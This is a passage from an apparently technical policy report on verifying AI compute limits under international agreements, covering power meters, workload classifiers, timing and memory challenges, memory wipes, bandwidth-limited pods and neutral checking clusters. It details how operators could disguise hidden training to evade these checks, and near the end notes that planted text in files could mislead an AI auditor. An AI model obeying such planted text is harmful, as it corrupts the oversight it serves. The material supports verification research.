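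A site meter is still useful as a check on the others. If the site's total is much higher than the rack meters and cooling system account for, some equipment may be drawing power without a meter. Inspectors must also look for hidden cables and backup generators, which a meter on the grid connection would miss. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the readings with the cooling equipment and the heat that leaves the building. To protect the operator's secrets, inspectors could read the meters on site under supervision, and the operator could examine a random sample of the devices.

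### Older power equipment and older chips

The bound uses only total energy, so an older, slow meter is good enough if it adds up consumption continuously. It doesn't have to follow the rapid changes within a training step.

The meter's accuracy matters more. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a laboratory meter connected to the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. That meter's stated accuracy implies an error of a little over 2 watts on a supply delivering 1,000 watts. A meter built into an old power distribution unit may be much less accurate, and the operator may control its software, so the verifier would do better to install its own meter.

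Suppose a server with eight A100s draws 5,000 watts and its meter adds 2 per cent uncertainty. That 100 watts of uncertainty, or 12.5 watts per chip, raises the bound from 0.34 to about 0.42.

The verifier also has to meter every power supply in a server, since a server can draw from several at once. In an ordinary cluster, the power distribution unit that feeds the servers may also feed storage and network equipment, which needs either a separate meter or its own allowance for overhead.

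The A100's energy figures can't simply be applied to older chips. *The Impact of GPU DVFS on the Energy and Performance* (2019) found that training at the most efficient clock speed instead of the default saved an average of 23.1 per cent of the energy on a P100, 14.5 per cent on a V100 and 8.7 per cent on a GTX 2080 Ti. The uncertainty from an unknown clock speed therefore differs between GPU models. Some older chips, however, have no format faster than the 16-bit one the operator declares. For those, *g* is 1, so hidden work can't exceed the capacity that the declared work leaves free.

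## Telling training from other work by its physical signals

A limit on total energy doesn't show what the energy was used for, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* covers only how much computation ran. Most compute rules restrict training but not inference. If a tenth of a cluster's computing time in a month is unexplained, the verifier needs to know whether the chips were training a model or answering unlogged customer requests, since both would leave the same gap in the records.

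Early proposals relied on records that cloud companies already keep. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that billing data allows a rough guess about who is planning a large training run, since a customer who rents many AI chips on a high-bandwidth network is much more likely to be doing so than others. The cloud company can also ask customers to declare their workloads and use the answers as a reference. By 2022, classifiers using such data could tell AI workloads apart with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. These records are much less useful when the company that keeps them is the suspect. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed workload classification that nobody can game as an unsolved problem, and several researchers worked on the problem in 2026 using physical measurements.

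### Why training looks different

The forward and backward passes of training are mostly arithmetic and keep the GPU busy. During the optimiser update that follows, the chip mainly moves gradients and weights in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly before the next step begins. Inference has no such update. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the update is the most distinctive feature of training.

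Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which takes heavy arithmetic, much like the forward pass of training. In decoding, it produces one token at a time and spends most of its time waiting for memory. A verifier that looks only at averages can easily mistake prefill for training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) found in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that 101 of 286 kinds of non-training work had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. The verifier therefore needs to see how the signal changes over time.

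### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp put a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in current, around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 ordinary five-second traces at ten million readings a second. Of these, 510 came from training and 170 from inference, using 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU.

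Their classifier is a pair of random forests, each of which combines the votes of many decision trees. The first decides whether a trace shows AI work, and the second whether that work is training or inference. On language models left out of its training data, the classifier was right 97 per cent of the time. (Always answering "training" would have scored 55 per cent on this collection.)

The recorder could sample much more slowly. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy fell only to about 95 per cent. A slower recorder could be cheaper and could also reveal less about the operator's model, which matters because other researchers have used physical signals from GPUs to recover a network's design and weights. An operator could reasonably insist on the slowest recorder that works, or on a device that reports only its classification.

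Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip from the optimiser update raised this to at least 98 per cent. They tuned the rule to cause no false alarms on their own recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back.

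The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models with reported figures. A hidden run would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, and the operator would have to explain all of them. For compute accounting, this slowdown may matter as much as the detection rate.

The probe doesn't register steady current, so it can't double as the energy meter. It also needs a cable to clamp around, which many data-centre GPUs lack because they are modules that plug straight into a circuit board.

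### The chip's own counters

A cheaper option is to use the readings GPUs already provide. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of them once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, without measurably slowing the work. They made 1,404 recordings on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and mistook 3.06 per cent of the non-training samples for training.

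A classifier trained on eight of the nine GPU types was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on the ninth when the work was undisguised. Classifiers trained on a single type were much less reliable, and one trained only on consumer cards was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs. A verifier would therefore want examples from a variety of chips, even if it can't get them from every model in the fleet.

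Rahman and Tajdari then tested the classifier on 20 families of disguise, leaving each family out of the training data in turn. It detected 92 per cent of the disguised workloads on average. Its lowest detection rate was 43 per cent, on a disguise designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

All these figures assume that the readings are genuine. The Manifund project proposal *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, from the developer of an earlier classifier based on these counters, acknowledges that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software and in the operating system could let someone insert false readings. Rahman and Tajdari would require tamper-resistant counters, signed messages and attested monitoring software, which older accelerators are unlikely to offer. On such hardware, their method seems best suited to a cloud company monitoring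 its customers, because the company controls the host machine. A verifier that distrusts the operator would do better with an external probe, although someone must install and guard one for each GPU monitored.

An ordinary electricity meter could expose some false GPU power readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power a desktop GPU reported with the power a smart plug measured at the wall, and for ordinary work the two rose and fell almost one for one. The plug also measured power used outside the GPU, which was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work but 180 to 230 watts for some disguised runs.

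### A hundred alarms an hour

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose the verifier samples each of 10,000 chips once an hour, and the classifier has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If none of the chips is training a model, the verifier gets 100 false alarms an hour, or 2,400 a day. At the 3.06 per cent rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would get 306 an hour.

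How much an alarm means depends on how many chips really are training. If the classifier detects 98 per cent of training, the hourly results are:

| Chips secretly training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 98 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 90 | 92% |

Inspectors could not follow up every alarm in the first row, but a large violation would occupy thousands of chips and clearly raise the total number of alarms. If the errors are independent, the number of false alarms typically varies by only about 10 from hour to hour, so even 50 chips running training would raise the total noticeably.

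Repeated sampling also helps the verifier judge individual chips. Suppose the verifier investigates only chips with at least four alarms in 24 hourly samples. If errors are independent, an innocent chip has a 0.009 per cent chance of reaching four, so the whole fleet would produce about one false case a day. If a disguise has only a 48 per cent chance of being detected in each sample, the verifier would still catch more than 99.9 per cent of the chips that used it all day.

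The classifier's errors are often not independent. If 100 chips run a permitted program that the classifier always mistakes for training, the same 100 chips will set off alarms every hour, and after a day the evidence against them will look overwhelming. Kimpson found an example when running Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The one trained on disguised examples flagged all the declared prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of it but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The 97 per cent accuracy therefore applies only to work that resembles the original collection. If a program keeps setting off alarms, the verifier should re-run a sample of it on the neutral cluster and, if the program proves harmless, add it to the classifier's examples.

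### Watching a whole site

Metering a whole site's power at a single point avoids the need for thousands of separate verdicts. In large-scale training, many chips compute together and then exchange gradients, typically about once a second. Their power draw falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this cycle even when the cycle's speed drifts. In simulations, the detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The strongest disguise tested hid training in 73 per cent of the windows.

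They then combined the evidence from a full day. For each window, let *p* be approximately the share of training-free windows with a score at least as high. The window then counts as

*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

The verifier multiplies these values together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row are enough. An ordinary window with *p* = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. If errors in different windows are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 0.1 per cent, however long the verifier watches.

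This test caught 87 per cent of runs with the strongest disguise within a day. Nearly all the others would have gone undetected however long the test ran, because their windows gave too little evidence of training. In a small experiment, though, training with the same disguise took 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

Some permitted work has a cycle similar to that of forbidden training. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk model evaluations and servers that only run prefill. An agreement might also allow small training runs, which the detector can't tell from forbidden ones by their cycle alone. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless cycles for each site.

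The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. In the simulations, one reading a second was enough to detect only a third of the undisguised runs. An old meter that is accurate enough to measure total energy may therefore be useless here. Batteries that smooth a site's power draw could also hide the cycle, so the meter should sit between them and the chips.

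### Comparing the signal with declared work

Kimpson also tested a form of option C, which matches physical signatures to declared work. The detector learned from recordings of permitted work, rather than from examples of training, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows containing training, including disguised training. When run continuously, it also found all 188 training episodes hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

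The method raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the GPU was busy for only 28 minutes. For declared inference, the data are consistent with a rate of zero to about six false alarms an hour. Across 10,000 chips, the upper figure would mean 63,000 false alarms an hour, so the method needs much longer tests on busy machines.

An alarm from this detector means the work is undeclared, but the work may not be training. The alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

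The recordings of permitted work have to be complete. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle GPU, the monitor was in alarm for almost all of the idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But when idle time was missing from the recordings used to train the detector and present in those used to set its alarm threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to work perfectly. The verifier should therefore test the monitor with its own training runs, including some that closely resemble the declared work. The verifier also has to supervise the recordings and spread them over several days, since a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days.

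### Conditions these studies did not test

The counters that Rahman and Tajdari used exist on NVIDIA GPUs since the Pascal generation (2016), but the oldest chip they tested was the A100 (2020). Both probe studies used an H200. A verifier would need new recordings for V100s, T4s and chips from other manufacturers.

Several users' jobs may run side by side on a shared server, but neither probe study tested one probe on several GPUs at once. Kimpson's declared work came from one small model with 168 million parameters, while a research cluster may run hundreds of programs that the verifier would have to record. The cluster may also train many small models that no agreement would restrict. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* investigates whether power patterns can distinguish training language models from training other networks, but only on one GPU.

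There is also little evidence for whole racks. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and the results for a whole site come from simulations.

Reinforcement learning may be the most important omission, because it mixes inference and training. None of these studies reports a test of it, and Gargiulo and Kulp's inference traces contain no decoding. In some systems, such as INTELLECT-2, separate computers generate the model's attempts at its tasks and never update its weights. A classifier could correctly label those computers as doing inference and still miss their part in the training run, which the verifier could find only by tracing where their output went.

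## Memory challenges, timing probes and limits on connections between chips

Meters and current probes observe the chips from outside. A verifier can also test a chip directly by giving it a task that it can finish in time only if its processors or memory are free. Or the verifier can restrict the connections between chips so that a large training run becomes too slow to be practical.

In a timed test, the verifier sends an unpredictable challenge, the chip computes an answer, and the verifier checks both the answer and how long it took. The operator can't prepare the answer beforehand, and a tight deadline leaves the chip little time for anything else.

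### SAGE, an early software-only test

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) used a timed test to establish which program an A100 was running. The verifier loads a small program onto the GPU, and the program computes a checksum from all of its own code and random values supplied by the verifier. The program uses every processing unit and as many registers (the chip's fastest storage) as it can. If someone alters it, the checksum should come out wrong or late. For example, extra instructions that need more registers have to use shared memory, which takes about 30 clock cycles to reach instead of four.

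Once a chip passes, it establishes a secret key with the verifier and from then on accepts only commands authenticated with that key. This gives an ordinary GPU some of the functions of an enclave.

But SAGE still runs the verifier's software in an Intel enclave, on the same machine as the GPU and about 500 nanoseconds from it, and the design also trusts the GPU's driver. An operator under a treaty would control both. The verifier also has to know the GPU's exact clock speed, and its program has to be the fastest possible for the task. If the operator found a faster version, it could use the time saved to forge the checksum.

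### Four ways to test whether a GPU is busy

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how busy a GPU was without identifying the program it was running. They tested four kinds of task on two NVIDIA GPUs, the older T4 and the H100, and ran language models alongside them to see how the timing changed.

| Task | Part of the GPU it occupies | GPU | Result |
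|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 | Slower beside a language model, especially a larger one |
| Repeated squaring | General-purpose cores | T4 | Steadier times, also slower beside language models |
| Matrix puzzle | Matrix units | H100 | Larger models caused longer delays |
| Memory test | 60 GB of GPU memory | H100 | More than 350 milliseconds slower if the data was elsewhere |

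The hash puzzle is a proof of work similar to Bitcoin's. The verifier can check a solution with a single hash, but the GPU has to find it by trial and error. The time this takes follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average over 100 puzzles varies by about 10 per cent. If hidden work took a tenth of the GPU's capacity and slowed the puzzles in proportion, the average would rise by 11 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 puzzles, the random variation falls to about 3 per cent and the slowdown should be clear.

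Repeated squaring gives steadier times because each step needs the result of the one before. The GPU can run many such chains at once, but it can't speed up a single chain by splitting it. Both tasks mainly use the general-purpose cores, while language models do most of their arithmetic on the matrix units. In the third task, the GPU uses those units to multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns until it finds a winning result. The verifier checks the products with Freivalds' test.

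These three tasks have to run continuously to measure how busy a GPU is over time. In ten-minute trials, they noticeably increased power use and slowed the language models. Their overhead would therefore matter least during hours that the operator declares idle, when they take no capacity away from legitimate work.

The memory test takes much less computation. The verifier fills 60 GB of the GPU's memory with random data that the operator can't compress. At random intervals of up to two minutes, it sends a number and asks for a hash that depends on the number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection, which delays the answer. The delay was clearly visible when a language model with 72 billion parameters took up so much memory that part of the data had to move. The test used hardly any power between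 challenges and barely slowed the permitted models, but it constantly occupied most of an H100's 80 GB.

### When the operator controls the hardware

Monfared and colleagues intend the tests to work even when the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host. But they describe the results as statistical signs of activity, not proof, and they did not set thresholds or measure error rates. Software on the host also measured the times in their tests, whereas a verifier would need its own clock.

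A correct answer that arrives on time doesn't show which GPU produced it. Monfared and colleagues use tiny rounding differences to identify the type of GPU, but this method can't distinguish two chips of the same model. They accept that an identical GPU might answer instead. For compute accounting this is a serious gap, because a spare chip could answer for a busy one. The verifier would have to challenge all the chips at once and rely on physical inspections to rule out spares.

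The memory test also limits how much a chip can store but not how much it can compute. If the test fills 60 GB on each of 128 H100s, the group still has about 2.6 terabytes free, while a training checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 0.84 terabytes. Training also needs memory for gradients and intermediate values, but the group could probably still train a model of this size. To prevent that, the verifier would have to fill almost all the memory, leaving no room for permitted work.

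A verifier could use smaller memory challenges to check that a declared model is where the operator says it is, by asking for a few randomly chosen values and timing the server's response. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, reading a server's own main memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, and fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds. A device right beside the server might be able to detect this difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration, and each server might need its own device. When the challenge fills a GPU's memory, the difference grows to hundreds of milliseconds, which was still clear when Monfared and colleagues tested a remote machine.

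### Wiping the memory

A verifier can use memory challenges to erase whatever a cluster has stored. The operator overwrites all of the cluster's memory with data the verifier specifies, and the verifier then asks for random parts of it. If the operator returns them all in time, there should be almost no room left for anything else.

Wiping every chip and disk forces hidden training to start again unless the operator has saved its progress elsewhere. In the earlier example, a cluster of 10,000 A100s can do about 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP in a week at an MFU of 50 per cent, so weekly wipes would limit any hidden run there to that amount if network taps prevented the operator from sending saved progress out of the cluster. A leak of 0.1 bits per token, at the same output per chip as in the earlier estimate, would take about 46 days to carry a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of this size. That is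 too slow to save a run's progress before each weekly wipe, though a smaller model would take less time.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun to test how long a wipe takes. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a version in which the machine generates the data itself from a short seed. Sending the data from outside over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours for a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage.

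If the data is generated from a seed, the operator could discard it and recalculate the right part when asked. Amodo prevents this by making each stored value the hash of several earlier ones, so that recreating one value means recalculating a long series. The processor in the tests could calculate 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for each answer. Amodo therefore chose a structure in which recreating a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes.

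This protection requires far more computation than simply filling the memory. With a single structure covering 130 gibibytes, the machine would have to calculate 9.1 trillion hashes to store 4.4 billion of them, which would take about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many smaller structures saves most of this work. From tests on an H200 server, samdorey estimates that wiping the volatile memory of a GB200 tray, one of the server units in NVIDIA's newer racks, would take 43 minutes. (This is a corrected figure, because Amodo's first analysis left out part of the security requirement.)

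Disks are much slower. Amodo's test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would need more than a day. A 43-minute wipe every week would take less than half a per cent of the cluster's time, but a weekly wipe that included a day for the disks would take 14 per cent. Moving the disks out of the servers, to where the verifier can record everything that passes in and out, might be cheaper than wiping them.

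The one-millisecond deadline prevents recalculation but leaves ample time to fetch data from another server, so the verifier has to wipe all connected machines at once or disconnect them from each other. samdorey expects less than a gibibyte to remain unwiped, mostly for the operating system and drivers, and considers the memory in network switches an open problem.

### Splitting the cluster into pods

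Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips running a trained model for customers. A verifier could therefore divide a cluster into small groups, called pods, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a 128-chip pod whose outside link can carry prompts and answers but is too slow for the gradients of a training run. The verifier would need to inspect and monitor the hardware but wouldn't need to see any code.

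In the most common form of joint training, each pod has its own copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the pods exchange gradients so that their copies stay identical. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the gradients take up 140 GB:

- At 400 gigabits per second, sending them takes 2.8 seconds.
- At 1 gigabit per second, it takes about 19 minutes.

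(Combining the gradients of several pods takes some extra traffic, which this leaves out.)

A pod of 128 H100s running at half its peak speed can process a million tokens for this model in 6.6 seconds. If it then has to wait 19 minutes, it is idle more than 99 per cent of the time. The slow link is still fast enough for ordinary inference, because at the rates assumed earlier for the outer network tap, 128 chips send out about 0.4 gigabits per second, most of it formatting.

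Limiting outgoing traffic doesn't prevent training within a pod, so the pod has to be small. One with 128 H100s would need about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP and five years to reach 10^25. Incoming traffic needs a limit too, since otherwise gradients could arrive at full speed. That second limit is awkward for services that accept video, because video takes far more data than text.

### Training methods that rarely communicate

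The calculation assumes that the pods exchange gradients after every step, but newer training methods communicate less often. In DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups exchange only the overall change in their weights. With eight groups, this worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Those models had at most a few hundred million parameters, but in 2024 Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers across three continents. The computers exchanged updates every 100 steps and compressed them from 32 bits to 8, which reduced communication 400-fold.

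Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, sends one part of the model at a time, keeps training during the transfer, and compresses the updates to four bits. Douillard and colleagues reported that it needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth for models with billions of parameters.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, such savings would change the average transfer time on a 1-gigabit link as follows:

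| Steps between exchanges | Bits per parameter | Transfer time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 19 minutes |
| 100 | 16 | 11 seconds |
| 100 | 4 | 2.8 seconds |
| 500 | 16 | 2.2 seconds |

The methods in the last two rows are no slower than ordinary training over the 400-gigabit link, so their savings fully offset the limit. In the last row, the pod would compute for about 55 minutes and then exchange updates for 19, losing only about a quarter of its time even if it stopped computing during the exchange. These methods may work less well for larger models or more groups, but a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP would need only about five pods of this size, fewer than the eight groups in the DiLoCo experiment.

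To restore the 19-minute delay against an exchange every 500 steps, the verifier would have to lower the limit further, to about 2 megabits per second. But at full speed, the pod's answers would take up about 4.4 megabits per second even as tokens with no formatting, so this limit would also prevent ordinary inference. At 100 megabits per second, the answers would fit if a machine outside the pod added the formatting. Exchanging 16-bit updates every 500 steps would then take about three hours for every 55 minutes of computing. Compressing the updates to four bits would cut the exchange to 47 minutes, and the pod could keep computing during that time.

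Connection limits can still make hidden training slower and more complicated, but they no longer look strong enough to rule it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called the approach especially promising in 2024, but also named advances in distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, published in March 2026, still recommends connection limits as one option, but warns that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against a determined operator.

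Reinforcement learning is even harder to limit this way, because pods that generate a model's attempts only have to send out text. But they also need to receive the latest weights, and 140 GB of weights takes 19 minutes to arrive at 1 gigabit per second. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping memory every few minutes, so that new weights are erased before they fully arrive. It also proposes occupying more than 95 per cent of the computation with proofs of work or memory, leaving at most 5 per cent for secretly generating attempts. The paper's guess is that either measure would make training with current algorithms infeasible, and that getting around it would take at least a year unless AI greatly sped up the research.

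A few minutes between wipes is far shorter than Amodo's estimate of 43 minutes. Each wipe would also erase the permitted model, which would take another 19 minutes to reload over the same link. The operator would need a local copy of the approved weights that the wipe does not erase, and the verifier would have to ensure that nothing else could use that storage.

### Tests and limits on older hardware

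Timing tests are likely to be less precise on older chips. A GPU that slows down when it gets hot will miss a deadline set for a new GPU, but a longer deadline gives chips that don't slow down time for other work. If completion times across a fleet vary by 10 per cent without any cheating, a single deadline can't reliably reveal hidden work that takes less than 10 per cent of the time. The verifier could measure each chip separately under supervision, but it would have to repeat the measurements as the chips age.

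The published tests also cover few older GPUs. Monfared and colleagues tried the hash puzzle and repeated squaring on the T4, but describe the memory test only on the H100. SAGE supports the A100 and relies on machine code that NVIDIA doesn't document, so engineers would have to adapt it for each earlier generation.

A wipe works only if the verifier knows how much memory there is. Main memory and disks usually sit in sockets, so someone could add or replace them between inspections. The memory of a data-centre GPU such as the A100 is inside the chip's package, which makes it much harder to change. An old cluster may also have slow hard disks. At 200 megabytes per second, filling a 10-terabyte disk takes about 14 hours, so removing the disks from the servers may be the only practical choice.

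Connection limits suit older clusters better. Each server holds only a few GPUs, which helps here as it does with network taps. Inspectors can trace the cables between servers, unplug them or swap them for slower ones. A pod of older chips also has less computing power. At half their peak speed, 128 A100s would need about 19 months to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with six months for H100s.

A pod used for inference must be large enough to hold a full copy of the largest model it serves. A trillion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers takes up a terabyte. That requires at least 13 A100s with 80 GB each, or 63 T4s with 16 GB each, before counting the memory for customers' conversations. An operator with older GPUs that have little memory may therefore have to choose between large pods and small models.

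## Neutral clusters for confidential checking

Re-running an operator's work means loading its weights, code, training data and customers' conversations onto a machine. The operator can't have sole control of that machine, because a verifier can't rely on a check that the operator carried out by itself. But the operator won't hand this material to a rival state either.

A neutral cluster is meant to satisfy both the operator and the verifier. The records enter a sealed site, where a program both sides have agreed on checks them. Only a short result leaves, such as a pass or fail for each record, and the parties then wipe the memory. The operator needs to be confident that nothing else can get out, and the verifier needs to be confident that the result is correct.

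The operator has to keep customer records until the verifier selects which ones to check, and this causes difficulties even before the records reach the site. Baker and colleagues note that prompts can contain medical data or classified intelligence, and that some AI companies offer a service that stores nothing. They suggest letting large customers keep their own logs, or limiting storage to a few days. The verifier could also select records soon after their hashes arrive, so that the operator can delete the rest. In the earlier example of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs, one day's traffic takes up about 3.5 petabytes, compared with 1,260 for a year. But nobody could later re-examine the deleted records with better tools.

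Baker and colleagues also consider exempting customers with little data, who would confirm their own usage instead. This is riskier for compute accounting because a customer might not notice that a somewhat smaller model had answered, and the operator could then claim to have done more computing than it did.

### Who has to trust which machine

In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, guards and runs the chips, while the operator, or someone it trusts, controls the room around them. Whoever controls the room can block radio signals with a metal enclosure, monitor every cable, supervise the staff and stop them from taking storage devices out. The operator doesn't have to trust the verifier's chips, because a malicious chip could leak information only through the agreed result, which is very short.

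In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues outline a scheme that combines special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate, "mutually verified" data centre for confidential computations. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that future treaties may have to cover the work of armed forces and intelligence agencies, in which case the mutually verified data centre would have to protect state secrets as well as commercial ones.

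Verifying a whole data centre to two rivals' satisfaction is difficult if both must trust the same chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya, advises researchers to give this goal a low priority. It notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a hidden function by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

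Cankaya's design therefore avoids shared chips by having the operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster, with hardware and software from different sources. The clusters sit in a sealed area inside the audited data centre and receive the same inputs through optical splitters. A result leaves the area only if their outputs match. Both sides still have to trust the splitters, one-way links and enclosures, but these contain no logic and either side can take samples to a laboratory.

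| | Baker and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|
| Location | At the audited site or elsewhere | At the audited site |
| Supplier of the chips | The verifier | Each party, for its own cluster |
| How the operator protects its secrets | It controls the room and all communication | It also checks every result before release |
| Why the verifier believes the result | Its own chips produced it | Its own chips produced it, and the others agree |

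The second design uses more compute because it repeats the work three times, but it lets the operator check the content of each result as well as its length.

### One record from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question and receives an answer. In Cankaya's design, the record of that exchange would go through these steps:

1. The question and answer cross the network tap, which hashes them along with other traffic.
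2. Both sides receive the hashes and note the time themselves, since a timestamp from the tap could hide information in its last digits. The operator checks the hashes against its own copy of the traffic.
3. The operator stores the traffic and adds an entry to its manifest, a list of what each series of hashes contains. The verifier may receive a public version that gives only a general label, such as "answer to a request".
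4. Later, the verifier picks one of these hashes at random and sends it to the neutral cluster over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, the receiving end has no light source, and the operator monitors the fibre for signals in the wrong direction.
5. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entry and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
6. Each party's cluster reassembles the question and answer from the packets and checks the traffic against the hash.
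7. Each cluster repeats the computation and compares the output with the record.
8. Each cluster applies the agreed rules, for example that the work was inference and used an approved model.
9. The clusters compare their results. If they agree, the operator's equipment converts the outgoing signal from light to electricity and back and changes its timing, which removes any message hidden in the light or the delays. Both sides receive a copy.

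If the record passes, the verifier may learn only that the hash it picked caused no problem. If it fails, the result can identify the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

Most of the settings in step 5, such as chip type and software versions, stay the same during normal inference. Only the batch size changes, so the operator has to log little more than one number for each pass through the model.

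Step 7 needs fast AI chips, which are too complex to secure completely. Cankaya would give each party a simple checking machine as well as a fast one. The simple machine sends the inputs to the fast one but withholds the recorded output, so a compromised fast machine can't copy that output and has to do the computation to pass. This protection is weaker in the quicker checks described earlier. In those, the fast machine processes the finished text, so it needs the recorded output as an input, and the simple machine can withhold only the activations.

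Three things can stop the process early:

| Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The operator can't supply data that matches the hash | The operator has failed the challenge |
| The re-run gives a different output | The parties investigate whether the settings were false, the equipment failed or the work was not as declared |
| The parties' clusters disagree | No result leaves, and the parties investigate |

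Requiring agreement gives every party a veto. An operator could block every adverse result by programming its own cluster to approve everything, but each block would start an investigation, which a covert operator wants to avoid. A verifier could abuse the veto too, because a deliberate disagreement can reveal one bit about the record. Cankaya proposes a fixed allowance for such faults and would treat any excess as suspicious. The allowance would have to be small, since even a few leaked bits could matter when the cluster handles weights and customer data.

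### Hosts, guards and inspectors

If the neutral cluster is inside the operator's data centre, confidential records never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But giving every data centre its own cluster creates more places where something could leak. A shared site would be easier to guard, but the operator would have to send its records there. The 30 training segments in the earlier example come with up to 60 checkpoints, about 72 terabytes in total. These would fit on a few large disks, so the volume of data isn't the main obstacle, but the parties would have to agree on how to protect the disks in transit.

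All these designs move some of the trust from chips to people. A guard might take a bribe, and an inspector might be a spy. Baker and colleagues argue that an operator already accepts the risk of bribed guards in its own data centres. For the risk of spying, they point to nuclear arms control, where host-country representatives accompany inspectors at all times. Cankaya suggests forming inspection teams from people with different backgrounds who watch one another, and continuously monitoring who enters and which devices they touch.

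These precautions are reasonable for a site that may be as small as three server racks, but they would be harder to maintain at hundreds of sites. Cankaya also warns that an attacker could rehearse on a secret copy of the equipment and use only methods that had worked reliably there. The attacker would still have to get past several layers of protection at once, on every attempt.

An operator might trust an international agency more readily than it would trust officials from a rival state. According to Baker and colleagues, such an agency could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. Cankaya's design lets both the verifier and a third party have a cluster there, so the parties don't have to choose.

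The parties also have to decide who or what may examine the records inside. Fixed software tests reveal the least, but their designers have to anticipate every problem. Human auditors can follow up on surprises, but they remember some of what they learned. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the intermediate results that auditors see, or even physically isolating auditors who volunteer for it. An AI agent could also follow up on surprises, and the parties could wipe its memory afterwards. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A dishonest operator might plant text in the files to mislead the agent, so the parties would have to test it against such attacks first.

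### Where the chips come from

Someone could alter a chip before it reaches the neutral cluster. Each party can reduce this risk by buying from suppliers it trusts, but that may not be possible if the cluster has to use the same chips as the operator.

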